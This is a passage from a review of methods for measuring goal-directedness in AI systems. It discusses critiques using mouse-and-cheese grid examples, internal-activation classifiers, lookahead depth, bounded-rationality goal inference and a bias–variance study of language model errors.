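Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every path is equally good, so a mouse that searches hard is indistinguishable from one that wanders. Both mice score 0 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid, so the two mice count as equally goal-directed. They raise the same problem with a stone that can't move, and with a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes.

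They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method might handle such cases because it accounts for what a system can do. But its formula gives no answer when a system's best possible result is the same as a random one, because the score is then zero divided by zero. That seems right, since we can't learn what the mouse wants from an experiment in which nothing it does makes a difference. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole raised the same difficulty. A practical remedy is to put some cheese in the grid, or to look inside the mouse for signs that it expects some.

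Their other main case concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it from other mice. The same problem arose in MacDermott and colleagues' own experiment, where the agent with the large goal seemed to want only the nearest squares.

Experiments can settle many of these questions one at a time. An experimenter can swap the cheese for bread or, as in outcome devaluation, feed the mouse cheese until it no longer wants any. Arghal and colleagues did something similar when they removed the door and left the key. No experiment can separate two goals that would lead to the same choices in every possible situation, but it is hard to see how such goals would differ. The main limitation is that experimenters can test only the alternatives they think of.

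The newer methods don't help with a third case, in which two mice compete for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to judge whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Everitt et al. and Arghal et al. tested only one model at a time.

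Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical of measuring goal-directedness from a system's internals. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's activations. Rajcic and Søgaard object that systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a classifier that works on one may fail on another. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tried to tell from each network's weights which task it had learned, but did no better than chance.

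This is weak evidence against the Sokoban and grid studies, because those researchers examined a network's activations while it worked on a problem, which should be more informative than its weights alone. The small networks also only sorted points into groups and had no outcome to steer towards. A stronger objection is that a mind may not need to represent its goal at all. Rajcic and Søgaard mention research on mice that found neurons tracking the animal's progress through a task, whatever the goal was.

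The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Orseau and colleagues already called their definition relative, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) similarly argues that a system has agency only relative to a frame of reference. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but two people using the same frame will measure the same speed. Likewise, two observers who agree on the possible goals, options and situations will calculate the same score. But nothing in nature determines the right list of possible goals, so there may be no single correct answer to how goal-directed a system is.

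### Does any score rise with lookahead depth?

If more planning makes a system behave more as though it has goals, a good measure of goal-directedness should rise as a planner looks further ahead. None of these studies tested this by changing only a system's lookahead depth.

In an open room, the robot with the charging dock would behave identically and get the same score whether it looked three or five steps ahead. At the three-tile wall, it gets round only if it looks five steps ahead, so the goal of reaching the dock would predict its moves much better at that depth than at three. MacDermott and colleagues' score should rise with depth where depth helps, but a better evaluator could raise it just as much. Everitt and colleagues' score shouldn't rise if lookahead counts as an ability, because the robot that stops at the wall is already doing as well as its lookahead allows.

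*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale, devised by Chiappetta and Mahari, that grades systems by how firmly they hold a goal rather than by how well they plan. A purely reactive system is at level 0, one that can restate its goal but is easily redirected is at level 1, and one that keeps its goal for a short time is at level 2. A navigation app would rank low no matter how well it planned routes.

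*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) comes closest to a test. It simulated five agents, which searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with several exits, some more rewarding than others. One model treated the agents' mistakes as random noise, with a level of competence much like the β for the mouse. The estimated competence did not differ significantly between the five agents, despite their different search depths.

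The researchers then fitted a model that estimated how deeply each agent had searched. It recovered the depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the model based on noise. This was an easy test, because the agents searched exactly as the model assumed. But the method also gave sensible results for human chess, estimating more search for stronger players and for games with more time per move. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), the observer similarly models an agent's plans as well as its goals, so that it doesn't mistake poor planning for a different goal. Lookahead depth can therefore be measured at least roughly from behaviour, but it is a different quantity from goal-directedness.

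In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same problems many times and separated their errors into *bias* and *variance*. Bias is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as it would if a model consistently pursued the wrong goal. Variance is the part that changes. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. This result seems to go against the idea that more thinking makes behaviour more consistent.

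Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes more consistent. If bias accounts for 6 points of error and variance for 4, variance's share is 40%. If training cuts them to 1 and 2, its share rises to 67%, although both have fallen. Something like this happened when Hägele and colleagues trained networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Both kinds of error shrank in larger networks, but bias shrank faster, so the networks' grasp of the goal improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

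A model can also reason for longer without looking further ahead, for example by writing several pages about its next move. When the researchers allowed models more reasoning, instead of comparing attempts that happened to be longer, the share of variance fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.
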